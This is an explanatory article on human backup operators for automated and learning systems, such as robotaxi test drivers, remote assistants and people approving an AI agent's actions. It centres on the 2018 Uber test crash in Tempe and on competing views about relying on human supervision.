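# Human backup operators for learning systems: when they work and when they fail

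## What a backup operator does

A backup operator is a person whose job is to step in when an automated system fails or reaches its limits. Backup operators are common where machines do work they cannot yet do with full reliability, on roads, in aircraft and, more recently, in software. The operator may sit inside the machine, at a remote desk or at an ordinary keyboard, and may have nothing to do for hours.

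A learning system is one still in development, whose behaviour changes through training or software updates while people use it. Exploratory deployment is real-world use of a system partly to find out where it fails. Developers use it because simulators and test tracks leave out much of what happens on a real street or in a real company's files. They usually assign a backup operator to limit the damage when the system fails.

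One kind of backup operator is the test driver in an automated car. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) describes the test programme of Waymo, an American robotaxi company. Trained operators in the driver's seat monitor the car and stand ready to take control if a conflict with other traffic seems likely, but otherwise they do not steer or plan the route. The industry calls them fallback test drivers. SAE International, an engineers' association that writes standards for the car industry, now has a skills certificate for the job, set out in *Automated Driving Fallback Test Driver Skill Certification* (2026).

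A remote assistant for a robotaxi works differently. On the morning of January 12, 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was loading children. The car sent a question to the company's assistance staff: "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt. This account comes from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary notice by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which is still investigating.

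An airline pilot in cruise is also a backup operator. The autopilot holds altitude and course, while the pilot compares the instruments with the flight plan and disconnects the autopilot if the two disagree. But the autopilot is a certified product that behaves the same way from one flight to the next, so the pilot is not backing up a learning system.

The last example is a person who supervises an AI agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks on a computer. Suppose the agent is clearing out a company's old files. Before it deletes a folder, it shows an approval prompt, and the person allows or refuses the deletion. Someone who has approved a hundred of these prompts may approve the next without checking it, a habit known as approval fatigue.

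### Watching, and answering calls

Backup operators do one of two jobs, which public discussion often conflates. The test driver and the pilot watch continuously and decide on their own when to step in. The remote assistant and the person at the approval prompt respond only when the machine sends a request.

Calls to an operator differ in what they require. A takeover request signals the person to take control. The car in Austin instead sent a request for information and went on driving itself. In remote assistance, a distant person gives a vehicle information or advice without driving it, whereas in remote driving that person steers and brakes. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) gives the example of a construction site with traffic cones in an unusual pattern. The car may send an agent a question about which lane the cones are meant to close. The agent can look at live camera feeds and a three-dimensional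 picture of what the sensors have detected, and can rewind the footage. In harder cases the agent can propose a path, which the car's software may follow or reject. Aurora, a developer of driverless trucks, described a similar set-up in a letter to US Senator Edward Markey, in which specialists respond to triggers from the truck and the system has no provision for remote driving.

Remote assistants have too many vehicles to watch each one continuously. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 assistants on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about one for every 43.

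A watcher can catch a failure that the system itself has not detected, but only by paying attention through long stretches in which nothing happens. A person on call doesn't have to keep watch, but learns of a problem only if the system detects it. A car whose software mistakes a school bus for a delivery van will not send a question about school buses. The person on call also has to work out what is happening in a scene that a watcher would already understand. In Austin, the car did send its question, and the failure was in the person's answer.

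Some operators do both. A person supervising an AI agent may answer its prompts and also read its output between them, ready to halt it. People often give the assurance that there is "a human in the loop" without specifying which of these jobs the human does.

For cars, the SAE levels of driving automation largely define what a backup operator does. The scale runs from 0 to 5, and only the middle levels are relevant to backup operators. At Level 2, the operator's job is to watch. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026) describes a Level 2 feature as supporting the driver in both steering and speed, with "continual driver supervision necessary". *Driving Automation Definitions*, a guide for lay readers, says, "If you're expected to pay attention, you're still driving".

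At Level 3, the car drives itself under defined conditions, such as a motorway traffic jam, and the person in the driver's seat must be ready to take over when asked. The 2021 edition of SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions* calls this person the fallback-ready user, and says a Level 3 system can keep driving for at least several seconds after it issues a takeover request. Under the standard's definition, as reproduced in FAME's *DDT fallback-ready user* (2025), the user is also expected to respond to evident vehicle failures, such as a burst tyre, even if no signal sounds.

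A Level 4 car must be able to stop safely on its own, and it is designed to need no human driver within its operating area. Waymo describes its robotaxis as Level 4, so its remote assistants advise the cars but do not drive them.

The levels describe the role for which engineers designed a feature, not how well anyone performs that role. A driver who stops watching a Level 2 car still has the driver's role and is neglecting it. The levels also do not describe the test programme. A prototype intended for Level 4 may still fail to stop safely, so someone has to watch it all the time during testing. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium's *AVSC Best Practice for In-Vehicle Fallback Test Driver Selection, Training, and Oversight* (2019), an industry guideline for tests of Level 4 and Level 5 cars, explicitly distinguishes the fallback test driver from the fallback-ready user of Level 3. The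 test driver in a future robotaxi therefore has to watch the car, as the driver of a Level 2 car does, even though the finished vehicle will not need anyone to watch it or stand ready to take over.

### The steps of a takeover

In a takeover, control passes from the automated system to a person. The operator has to notice that something is wrong, understand what it is, decide what to do, and act. These steps overlap in practice, and an experienced driver may brake before identifying the hazard, but each step can fail separately.

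Noticing is the easiest part of the job to observe from outside. Gerling Konrad, Berrio and colleagues (2023), in *Classification of Safety Driver Attention During Autonomous Vehicle Operation*, pointed an infrared camera at people playing the part of safety drivers in Sydney and compared each person's head direction with the positions of pedestrians and vehicles that the car's sensors had detected. This method can establish that someone faced a pedestrian, but not that they understood the car wasn't going to stop.

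Two well-known weaknesses affect noticing in particular. Vigilance decrement means that people get worse at detecting rare signals the longer they watch for them. Automation complacency means that people don't check an automated system enough, typically because it seldom fails.

All four steps have to fit into the time budget, which is the time between the first sign of trouble and the moment when it is too late to act. That moment comes before the crash itself. For example, a car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour, or about 14 metres a second, would reach an obstacle 50 metres ahead in 3.6 seconds without braking. Hard braking from that speed takes roughly 14 metres, so the driver must begin it within the first 36 metres, and the time budget is about 2.6 seconds. A driver who needs 2.2 seconds to get from the first sign to the brake pedal stops in time. The margin is only about 0.4 seconds,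 so a driver who glances at a screen for one second at the wrong moment would brake too late.

Researchers define takeover time as the interval from the critical event, or from the takeover request, to the person's first control action. Measured times vary widely with the situation, and a quick first action can still be wrong.

A developer can give the driver more time to respond or help the driver respond faster. *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety* argues that any need to intervene must leave the driver enough time to respond, which makes the available time a design requirement. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium lists anticipating a failure as the first of the test driver's two main duties and controlling the car after a failure as the second. A driver who already suspects that the car will misjudge the next junction has done part of the noticing and understanding before the failure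 occurs.

Approval prompts put much less time pressure on the operator, since the agent waits for an answer. The difficulty is instead in the second step, understanding what the proposed action would do. Someone watching an agent that acts without asking is under time pressure again, because software can delete files faster than anyone can read their names.

### How many failures get through

The basic arithmetic of a human backup is a multiplication. Koopman and Osyk (2019), in *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, treat the test car and its supervisor as one combined system. Its failures include the product of two quantities, the rate at which the automation fails and the rate at which the supervisor does not successfully deal with the failure. With the miss rate defined as the share of system failures that the backup operator does not catch in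 time, this gives:

uncaught failures per hour = system failures per hour × miss rate

A response counts as a miss if it comes late, or if it is wrong and leaves the danger in place. Koopman and Osyk write that the total "includes" this product. The total also has to cover dangers the operator creates, for example by braking hard for no reason in front of a lorry.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a test car makes a dangerous error once in 10 hours of driving and its operator misses 2 per cent of these errors. The rate of uncaught errors is then 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002 per hour, or one in 500 hours. A fleet of 50 such cars, each driving 8 hours a day, covers 400 hours daily and should expect four uncaught errors every five days. The developer then releases a better version that errs only once in 100 hours. If the operators still miss 2 per cent, uncaught errors fall to one in 5,000 hours.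 If they now miss 20 per cent, the rate is again one in 500 hours, and the cars are no safer than before. Koopman and Osyk warn of a shift in this direction, as supervision becomes harder when the automation matures.

For an operator who only answers calls, the miss rate includes every failure that produces no call, plus the calls that the operator mishandles. If the system never recovers by itself and calls for help in 90 per cent of its failures, and the operator mishandles 2 per cent of those calls, the miss rate is 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.02, or 11.8 per cent. (These figures are also invented.) Better staff could lower that to 10 per cent at best, and lowering it further would require the system to detect more of its own errors.

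Neither factor is easy to measure from a test log. Operators often take control as a precaution, and *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* acknowledges that what happens with an operator on board may differ from what the same car would have done alone. Counting how often the automation turned off does not help much either, because people use the word "disengagement" for the end of a planned test or a driver's rest break as well as for a near miss. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium avoids the word for that reason. Misses are even harder to count, since a failure that nobody caught and that hurt nobody may leave no trace.

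One remedy is the seeded failure, a fault inserted deliberately to test whether the operator notices it. Because the tester knows how many faults were inserted, they can calculate the share that the operator missed. The consortium recommends fault injection for training on closed courses and in simulators, and rules it out on public roads. That is sensible, but it means the measured miss rate comes from people who know they are in training.

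### Why a learning system is a special case

An exploratory deployment of a learning system is meant partly to expose failures, whereas an airline pilot can regard an autopilot failure as a rare event. *The Lesson Learned from the Tempe Arizona Autonomous Driving System Testing Fatality*, a commentary on the 2018 crash in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, points out that the company was running the car to find and fix defects, and that the human driver was there because everyone expected some. The consortium therefore wants test drivers who are interested in new technology but not naively confident in it, and who expect the system to fail.

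Operators cannot know in advance how the system will fail. Developers can brief them on known limitations, and the consortium asks developers to keep a list for this purpose, but the list cannot include the failures that an exploratory deployment is meant to discover. This most affects understanding and deciding. Operators can recognise a fault they have rehearsed and apply a ready response, but they have to work out a new one in the same amount of time.

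A software update can also change the car's behavior overnight, so a driver who has learned over several weeks that the car always slows for a certain bend may no longer be right. The consortium therefore recommends briefings at least once a day that cover every change since the crew's last test, and periodic written tests on the current hardware and software. Updates continue after a company begins to carry passengers. According to the NTSB, on December 10, 2025, a month before the Austin incident, Waymo notified the US road safety regulator of a recall to update the software of 3,067 vehicles after reports of its cars passing stopped school buses.

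Updates to the vehicle also make its failure rate and the operator's miss rate harder to estimate. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) notes that the usual statistical models assume a constant probability of failure per mile, which requires a finished vehicle and unchanging conditions, whereas developers typically update automated vehicles during road testing. A constant rate may still be an adequate first approximation if separate, conventional safety subsystems catch most of the learning components' errors. Otherwise, the analyst has to treat the failure rates before and after an update as two unknowns, and miles driven on the old version are only indirect evidence about the new one. The operator's past miss rate is also only indirect evidence, because it was measured on the errors of an earlier version.

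## The 2018 Uber test crash in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on March 18, 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a main road away from any crosswalk. The car was a Volvo SUV controlled by a driving system that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had added and was still developing. Rafaela Vasquez, the backup operator, sat in the driver's seat with instructions to keep her hands and foot hovering over the controls and to log unusual events on a tablet.

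The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash from sensor logs, phone records and cabin video. Together, these records show what the system had detected and where the operator was looking at the same moment.

### The last six seconds

The car was on its second lap of an 18-kilometre test loop and had been driving itself for 19 minutes. It was travelling at about 71 kilometres an hour on a dry road under streetlights.

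| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg; system classifies her as a vehicle outside the car's path | Looking down |
| 5.2 | Laser scanner registers an unknown object; system assumes it is stationary | Looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Classification switches between vehicle and unknown object; predicted path switches between standing still and moving along the next lane | Looking down |
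| 2.6 | Classification changes to bicycle, at first stationary, then moving along the next lane | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Unknown object again, now partly in the car's lane; system plans to steer around it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Bicycle, fully in the car's path; system recognises an emergency and suppresses braking for one second, with no alert | Looking down |
| About 1 | Braking still suppressed | Looks up |
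| 0.2 | Suppression ends; an alert sounds and the system plans a gradual slowdown | Looking ahead |
| 0.02 | Steering input switches the automation off | Begins to steer left |
| 0 | Impact at 63 kilometres an hour | |

Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The sensors detected Herzberg in good time, but the software failed to predict where she was going. It predicted an object's path from the object's past positions and a goal typical of that kind of object. Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the past positions, as if the object had just appeared. It predicted that a vehicle or a bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along that lane, and it treated an unknown object as stationary. None of these predictions had her crossing the road. Uber had also not included crossing mid-block among the possible goals for pedestrians. The system could still have predicted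 a crossing from the measured speed of someone it consistently classified as a pedestrian, but it never classified Herzberg as one.

Uber's rules for emergencies then used up most of the time that remained. The system counted a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision would require braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, about 0.7 g, or changing the braking more abruptly than a set limit. It then delayed braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. Uber added this delay because it feared the car would brake violently for hazards that did not exist. If the danger persisted, the car used the permitted braking only if that could still prevent a collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed gradually, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard merely to soften an impact. The car therefore depended most on its operator in the emergencies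 that left her the least time to act. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* places the alert at the start of the delay, but the NTSB's timeline places it at the end.

An alert 1.2 seconds before impact would have given Vasquez little extra time, since she looked up on her own about 0.2 seconds later. A useful warning had to come earlier, while the system was still reclassifying what it had detected. *Death By Uber 4*, Green's critique of the investigation, faults the system for not alerting her at that stage. Warnings that early would probably also have produced false alarms, which Uber was trying to reduce.

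### What the operator did

The car spent 39 minutes on public roads that night. Vasquez was looking down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34 per cent of the time it was moving. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds and came one lap before the crash, on the same stretch of road. In the nearly three minutes before the crash she looked down 23 times, and seven of those glances lasted at least three seconds. During the last glance, which lasted five seconds, the car travelled about 100 metres.

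Records from a streaming service show a television programme playing on Vasquez's account from 9:16 to 9:59 p.m., which covers the whole drive. She told investigators that she had been using the tablet just before the crash, but its log contains no input from her in the last 19 minutes. Her lawyers later said, according to Newsday (2023), that she was looking at a work messaging program on a company phone on her knee while the programme played on her own phone on the passenger seat. Cabin video shows her putting a phone in the console, out of the camera's view, before the drive. The video therefore does not show which screen she was looking at, but in either version she was looking away from the road.

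Little in the operator's record suggested she was a risk. She had completed at least three weeks of training, had no disciplinary record at Uber and had received a performance award for the last quarter of 2017. The NTSB ruled out inexperience, fatigue and intoxication as factors. By its count, she had completed this route 73 times in autonomous mode since her training, although Wired's *‘I’m the Operator’* (2022) counts the two laps that night as her 72nd and 73rd.

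She had also handled a takeover request a little over 19 minutes before the crash. The system signalled that it was disengaging, and three seconds later she took control, logged the event and switched the automation back on. That night, at least, she responded when the system alerted her but missed the failure for which it gave no useful warning.

### How much time an attentive operator would have had

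When the system first detected Herzberg, the car was still coming out of a curve beneath an overpass. Drivers in a curve seldom scan beyond their own lane, so the NTSB accepted that even an attentive operator might not have seen her then. By 3.9 seconds before the collision, the car was on a straight stretch of road 74 metres from the point of impact, and Herzberg was entering the adjoining lane, where drivers normally look.

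Police tests on that road surface showed that the car could brake at 0.92 g, which would stop it from this speed in 2.1 seconds. Investigators concluded that an operator could have stopped short of the impact point by braking hard within 1.9 seconds of leaving the curve, or within 3.5 seconds of the first detection. From these figures, the NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to detect Herzberg and begin to respond.

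The lower figure is cautious. It is close to the time to impact minus the stopping time, but a car takes longer to cover the same distance when it is braking. Calculating by distance instead gives a time budget of about 2.6 seconds, because hard braking needs about 22 of the 74 metres, which leaves 52 metres at 20 metres a second.

Vasquez looked up with about one second left and began to steer just before the impact. She responded quickly once she was looking at the road, but she had already lost most of her time at the first step of the takeover, noticing the danger.

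It is less certain that every attentive operator would have avoided the crash. Four days afterwards, a police officer driving the same car at walking pace at night could see a colleague standing with a bicycle from 194 metres away. The test showed that a person there was visible, but the driver knew to expect someone. Tempe's police chief at first called the collision difficult to avoid. Her department later judged it "entirely avoidable", as Wired reports, and calculated that Vasquez could have stopped about 13 metres short. Green argues that some normal drivers would have hit Herzberg anyway. The evidence supports little more than the NTSB's conclusion that an attentive operator would "likely" have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

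### What the company did

Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. One sat behind the wheel and watched the road, while the other logged events on a laptop. Uber then gave both tasks to a single operator, with a tablet to make logging simpler. It told the NTSB that the change allowed it to run more test vehicles. Former employees told Wired that the company's leaders demanded that operators "crush miles", and some had heard that the purpose was to spread labour costs over more driving. Uber denies that cost was a factor.

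The NTSB treats the second person as a lost safeguard, someone who might have spotted the hazard and whose presence reminded the driver of her duties. A single operator also had to look away from the road to log events on a tablet. This did not directly cause the Tempe crash, since Vasquez was not using the tablet.

Uber had removed another safeguard by switching off Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking whenever Uber's system was driving. It did so because the two sets of radars used the same frequencies and the Volvo's brake controller had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. But Uber's system was weaker in some respects. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk and found that its emergency braking alone would have avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to under 16 kilometres an hour in the other three. Volvo's warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before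 impact, compared with 0.2 seconds for Uber's.

Volvo's simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but a track test gives its results some independent support. Thatcham Research, in Britain, drove the same model at the same speed towards a moving dummy with a bicycle, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

With these safeguards gone, safety depended heavily on whether the operator was watching. Each car had a camera facing the driver, but supervisors rarely reviewed the video, usually only after someone had reported a possible violation. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's. Uber still caught 18 operators breaking its ban on phones between April 2017 and February 2018, and it retrained nine and dismissed nine. With so few checks, the real number may have been much higher.

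Two of the dismissed operators told Wired that they would not have taken out their phones with a colleague beside them. One, Adam Caplinger, had reported himself for taking a photo at a red light. Video showed that he had kept typing after the car started moving, but he did not remember doing so. His case suggests that self-reporting is a poor substitute for checking video, since operators may not know how long they looked away.

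Uber expected its operators to step in only when a collision was imminent, not because the system had made an error or misclassified an object. An operator following this rule has to let the early part of the time budget pass. The rule was hard to reconcile with the company's training, in which operators practised anticipating hazards, including jaywalking pedestrians. The rule did not decide the outcome in Tempe, because Vasquez saw no early sign to act on.

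Nobody at the company had the sole job of assessing the combined effect of these decisions. The Advanced Technologies Group employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety division, no dedicated safety manager and no formal safety plan. Its head of operations, who had no background in safety management, was also responsible for safety.

Five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's self-driving truck division, emailed executives and lawyers to warn them about the cars. According to Fortune (2018), he wrote that they were routinely in accidents that caused damage, usually because of the operator's behaviour or the technology, and that a car had been damaged nearly every other day in February. Wired reports that he also urged the company to restore the second operator. Uber's records for the NTSB list only 37 crashes and incidents over about a year and a half, and in 33 of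 them another vehicle hit the test car. But those records cover only cars that were driving themselves at the time, which may explain part of the difference from Miller's account.

### Causes and the criminal case

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her personal phone distracted her throughout the trip. It said Uber contributed to the crash through inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and a lack of measures against automation complacency, all of which it attributed to an inadequate safety culture. It also listed as contributing causes Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and the Arizona transportation department's insufficient oversight of testing. Arizona did not require developers to apply for permission before testing with an operator on board.

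Green finds this ranking inconsistent. The NTSB calls prolonged distraction a typical effect of automation complacency and faults Uber for failing to guard against it. Green thinks the company that created those conditions had far more time and knowledge to prevent the death than Vasquez did.

Much of the dispute is about what "probable cause" means. Green suspects that investigators reserve the term for the last event that could have changed the outcome, which in Tempe was the operator's lapse. The NTSB does not assign fault. Its evidence also suggests more than complacency, since the agency describes the 26.5-second look as deliberate and Uber had banned phones. But replacing Vasquez with another operator would have left all of Uber's contributing causes in place.

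The only criminal case was against the operator. About a year after the crash, prosecutors announced they would not charge Uber. In August 2020 a grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide, and Wired put the possible sentence at four to eight years in prison. On July 28, 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. If she completed probation, the conviction could become a misdemeanour. Newsday reports that her lawyer told the court Uber should share the blame because it had sent her out without a second employee. The prosecutor answered that watching the road had been her only job. The case has since become a natural example for those who argue that backup operators take the blame for the failures of the systems they supervise.

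The NTSB also recommended that the federal road safety regulator require developers to submit a safety self-assessment before testing on public roads, and that the regulator evaluate these assessments. The NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*, a later overview, still lists the lack of federal risk-management requirements for such testing as a safety problem.

### What changed afterwards

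Uber stopped all its road tests after the crash and resumed them in December 2018, on a loop of about 1.6 kilometres in Pittsburgh. By then it had changed both the car and the way it used operators. The evidence for the two sets of changes differs a good deal.

| | At the time of the crash | From December 2018 | Reported test of effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in the car | One | Two | None |
| Check on attention | Cabin video, seldom reviewed | Camera that sounds a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds and alerts a supervisor | None |
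| Limit on driving time | 10 hours | 4 hours per shift in the driver's seat, with a break after 2 | None |
| Volvo's warning and emergency braking | Off | On | Volvo's simulation; track tests |
| Uber's emergency braking | Suppressed for one second; no hard braking merely to soften an impact | No suppression; brakes even if only to soften an impact | Uber reported no increase in false alarms |
| Prediction of paths | Past positions lost at each reclassification | Past positions kept; mid-block crossing allowed for | Uber's simulation of the crash |
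| Top speed in tests | 72 kilometres an hour | 40 kilometres an hour | None |

The tests all examined the machine. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 88 metres away and began braking more than four seconds before the original impact, which prevented the collision. This is good evidence that Uber had fixed the faults behind this crash, but weaker evidence about other failures, since the engineers already knew what the software had to recognise. The tests of Volvo's braking were also limited, because they examined the standard system rather than one installed alongside Uber's software. Euro NCAP, the European crash-test programme, tested the same generation of technology on another Volvo model. That car avoided a crossing adult at up to 60 kilometres an hour, but the car in Tempe was travelling faster.

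The measures aimed at the operator are supported by judgement rather than measurement. The NTSB concluded that the second operator and the live monitoring of attention begin "to address the oversight deficiencies", but it did not report how many failures operators missed before or after the change. The chime could plausibly have helped. If it had sounded three seconds into Vasquez's last look down, she could have looked up about three seconds before impact instead of one. A supervisor might also have noticed her earlier glances well before that night.

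Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so a car braking from 40 kilometres an hour needs less than a third of the distance it needs from 72.

The four-hour limit is a sensible precaution against fatigue, but it would not have affected this crash, because Vasquez had been driving for about 45 minutes.

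## Four views on relying on a human backup

The Tempe crash can support different conclusions about backup operators. One is that nobody can watch a reliable machine attentively for long, so safety should not depend on anyone doing so. Another is that Uber supervised its operators badly, and that a more careful company could rely on its operators. Some engineers would rather have the machine call for help than have people watch it. Some critics think that, whatever the company intended, an operator mainly serves to take the blame when the machine fails.

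These views overlap, and most writers hold more than one. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who has worked on the safety of self-driving cars for about 30 years, has given arguments for at least three of them.

### People watch reliable machines badly

The classic source is Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper on industrial plants and flight decks. Bainbridge argues that a designer who considers people unreliable automates as much of their work as possible and leaves the operator whatever the designer could not work out how to automate. The operator usually still has to check that the automation is working and, when it is not, take over or call someone more experienced. Bainbridge argues that automation makes people worse at both tasks.

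Manual skill fades without use. Experienced operators can move a plant to a new output level smoothly with few adjustments, while a beginner's corrections make the process swing back and forth around the target. An expert who has only watched for a long time may perform like a beginner. A takeover also tends to come when something has already gone wrong, which is when the operator needs more skill than usual.

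Operators' knowledge also fades, because people learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing the result, which a watcher seldom does. Bainbridge reports a concern that the automated plants of her day depended on the skills of former manual operators, and that later generations of operators would not have those skills. A watcher also lacks an up-to-date picture of the process. Manual operators sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the plant was doing. Someone who must take over at once has very little information to act on.

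Bainbridge also says, citing vigilance experiments, that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention on a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. An automatic alarm must therefore do the monitoring. But someone has to notice when the alarm stops working, and operators do not closely check equipment that has worked well for a long time. Requiring them to keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

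The last step of her argument would apply even to a person who never got bored. Engineers often install a computer because it can decide faster than a person and weigh more factors. The person then cannot check each decision as it happens, and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. If the engineers automated the task because human judgement was inadequate, that same judgement is a poor check on the computer. "The human monitor has been given an impossible task," Bainbridge writes. This step is weaker for driving, since a test driver who is looking at the road can see that the car is heading for a pedestrian.

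Bainbridge accepts that some systems can depend on a human backup. She recommends alarms, simulator practice, a short period of manual control in each shift, and automatic shutdown wherever stopping is simple and cheap. If a process can safely keep running for several minutes, she accepts that a person may work out the problem and shut the process down. Failures that develop within a few seconds and without warning need a reliable automatic response. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she says, they should not build the plant. She also expects the most successful automation, which seldom needs human intervention, to require the most spending on operator training.

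MITRE (2021), a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, drew a harsher conclusion, writing that "humans make poor safety drivers". People need time to grasp a situation, and ordinary drivers have no formal training in their car's automation. MITRE therefore suggested that systems with a human fallback might be more dangerous than fully automated ones, and that gradual deployment with people in the loop might not be feasible.

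Koopman gives a hypothetical example in *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety*. If a car stops at only half of all stop signs, its driver will be ready to brake at every one. If it has stopped at 999 in a row, hardly any driver will be ready when it runs the thousandth.

But removing an operator who monitors poorly improves safety only if the machine is safer alone, and during an exploratory deployment it usually is not. An operator who misses half of a car's failures still catches the other half, so removing that operator makes the same car more dangerous unless the operator's own mistakes cause more harm than the operator prevents. MITRE's suggestion is more plausible as a comparison between two different cars, because a company that relies on a human backup may put a car on the road that it would otherwise have kept on a test track.

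Defenders of test drivers reply that people already supervise machines safely. The blog post *Safety Drivers for Robocars* compares the job with using cruise control, which handles the pedals while the driver steers and adjusts the speed every few miles. The post argues that these frequent interventions keep drivers alert. One rarely hears of a driver who failed to brake when the traffic ahead slowed, though that impression isn't based on a count. The comparison supports Bainbridge's view as much as it counters it, because it attributes drivers' alertness to how much cruise control leaves them to do.

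### Trained operators can catch the right kinds of failure

Koopman and Osyk accept that supervisors are imperfect, and set out what a developer must show before relying on them. They want each road-testing programme to have a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough. It has to establish three things:

- the supervisor is alert and able to respond to a failure in time;
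- the supervisor then deals with the failure adequately;
- the machine's failures follow a pattern that a person can supervise effectively.

This requires evidence of how the operator performs over whole shifts and during realistic failures. An operator with a training certificate may have stopped watching by the third hour, and a driver may react quickly but steer the wrong way.

The requirement on the machine is less familiar. Developers normally try to show that failures are rare. But if supervision gets harder as the car improves, as Koopman and Osyk warn, safety can get worse partway through development. These invented figures show how:

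| Dangerous errors by the car | Share the operator misses | Uncaught errors |
|---|---|---|
| One in 10 hours | 2% | One in 500 hours |
| One in 50 hours | 30% | One in 167 hours |
| One in 200 hours | 60% | One in 333 hours |
| One in 1,000 hours | 90% | One in 1,111 hours |

The car that errs once in 50 hours is three times as dangerous as the crude early version. Improving the car makes it safer only if its error rate falls by a larger factor than the operator's miss rate rises. The miss rate cannot exceed 100 per cent, so once the car errs less than once in 500 hours, it is safer than the early version even if the operator is asleep. Until then, the company should supervise its operators more closely as the car improves, even though its engineers may feel they can relax.

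The pattern of failures also includes how they appear to the driver. In *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety*, which covers cars sold to the public, Koopman separates limitations from misbehaviour. A car that never responds to traffic lights has an obvious limitation, and its driver can handle every light. A car that stops at most lights but not all is arguably more dangerous, because the driver will come to expect it to stop. Even a professional driver may be unable to correct sudden swerving or acceleration in time, and Koopman classes such behaviour as a design defect. The distinction is also useful for test cars, and Uber's car in Tempe did badly by it because it briefly suppressed braking in emergencies.

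Supporters of human supervisors often argue that they are necessary. Gerling Konrad and colleagues describe a general consensus that automated vehicles will need human supervisors in the short to medium term to handle the unusual situations that inevitably arise. They propose monitoring the supervisor's attention and, when it lapses, warning the person or reducing the automation. However, the need for supervisors doesn't show that they are good enough at the job.

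Marc Green, an expert witness on human factors and a critic of the Tempe investigation, thinks no single person could meet the requirement to stay alert. He calls it "nonsense" to suppose that anyone could watch the same monotonous road with focused attention for 73 laps. Koopman and Osyk's argument doesn't require perfect attention, because their calculation allows for some misses. But it doesn't justify testing on public roads until the developer has measured how often operators miss failures.

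### The machine should ask for help

Bainbridge proposed an alarm to deal with the half-hour limit on sustained attention, and some engineers design the whole system around one. The machine monitors itself and alerts a person when it has trouble, so nobody has to watch while nothing is happening. Level 3 cars and robotaxis with remote assistants depend on this idea.

Koopman, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, makes a good case for remote assistants. He argues that developers cannot train a car for every unusual situation. Each one is rare, but there are so many that a large fleet will keep meeting them. Some combine ordinary things in an unfamiliar way. For example, a person may be standing at a stop sign with one hand on the pole. If the pole is fixed in the ground, the car should stop, let the person cross and drive on. If the person is a construction worker holding the sign,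 the car should wait until the worker turns it round. People can usually tell these scenes apart by common sense, which Koopman says machine learning lacks.

He therefore favours letting the computer do most of the driving while people supply judgement when the computer's is not enough. "There's nothing wrong with using remote assistants — if done safely," he writes. He thinks robotaxis are currently viable without them only under highly constrained conditions. Bainbridge's paper offers some support for this division of work, since she found that people can be impressive problem solvers when not under time pressure.

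The arrangement has to meet four conditions. The car must detect in time that it needs help. The assistant must be able to understand the scene and have enough time and control to resolve the problem. Assistants must also make dangerous mistakes only rarely, because the car often cannot correct them. Koopman (2026) uses the Austin school bus incident as an example of such a mistake.

Relying on a human backup works only if the machine can detect when it is in trouble, since otherwise nobody gets a call. Koopman considers this far from solved, because machine learning tends to be overconfident in situations missing from its training data. A system trained on dry and wet roads may treat a damp road as one or the other and choose the wrong speed without registering any uncertainty.

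A supporter could answer that the machine only has to detect signs of a problem, not diagnose it. In Tempe, an alert that went off whenever classifications kept changing might have warned the operator in time.

A sensitive rule produces false alarms. Suppose a car gets into real difficulty once in 1,000 kilometres and detects it every time, but also calls for help needlessly once in 10 kilometres. About 99 of every 100 calls are then needless. The person answering them has to spot a rare event among many that look routine, which is the task the calls were meant to remove. Bainbridge similarly warned that too many flashing red lights in a control room confuse the operator.

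### The operator takes the blame

A fourth group of writers looks at who is held responsible after a failure. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The nearest operator takes most of the moral and legal responsibility despite having had limited control, which protects the technological system.

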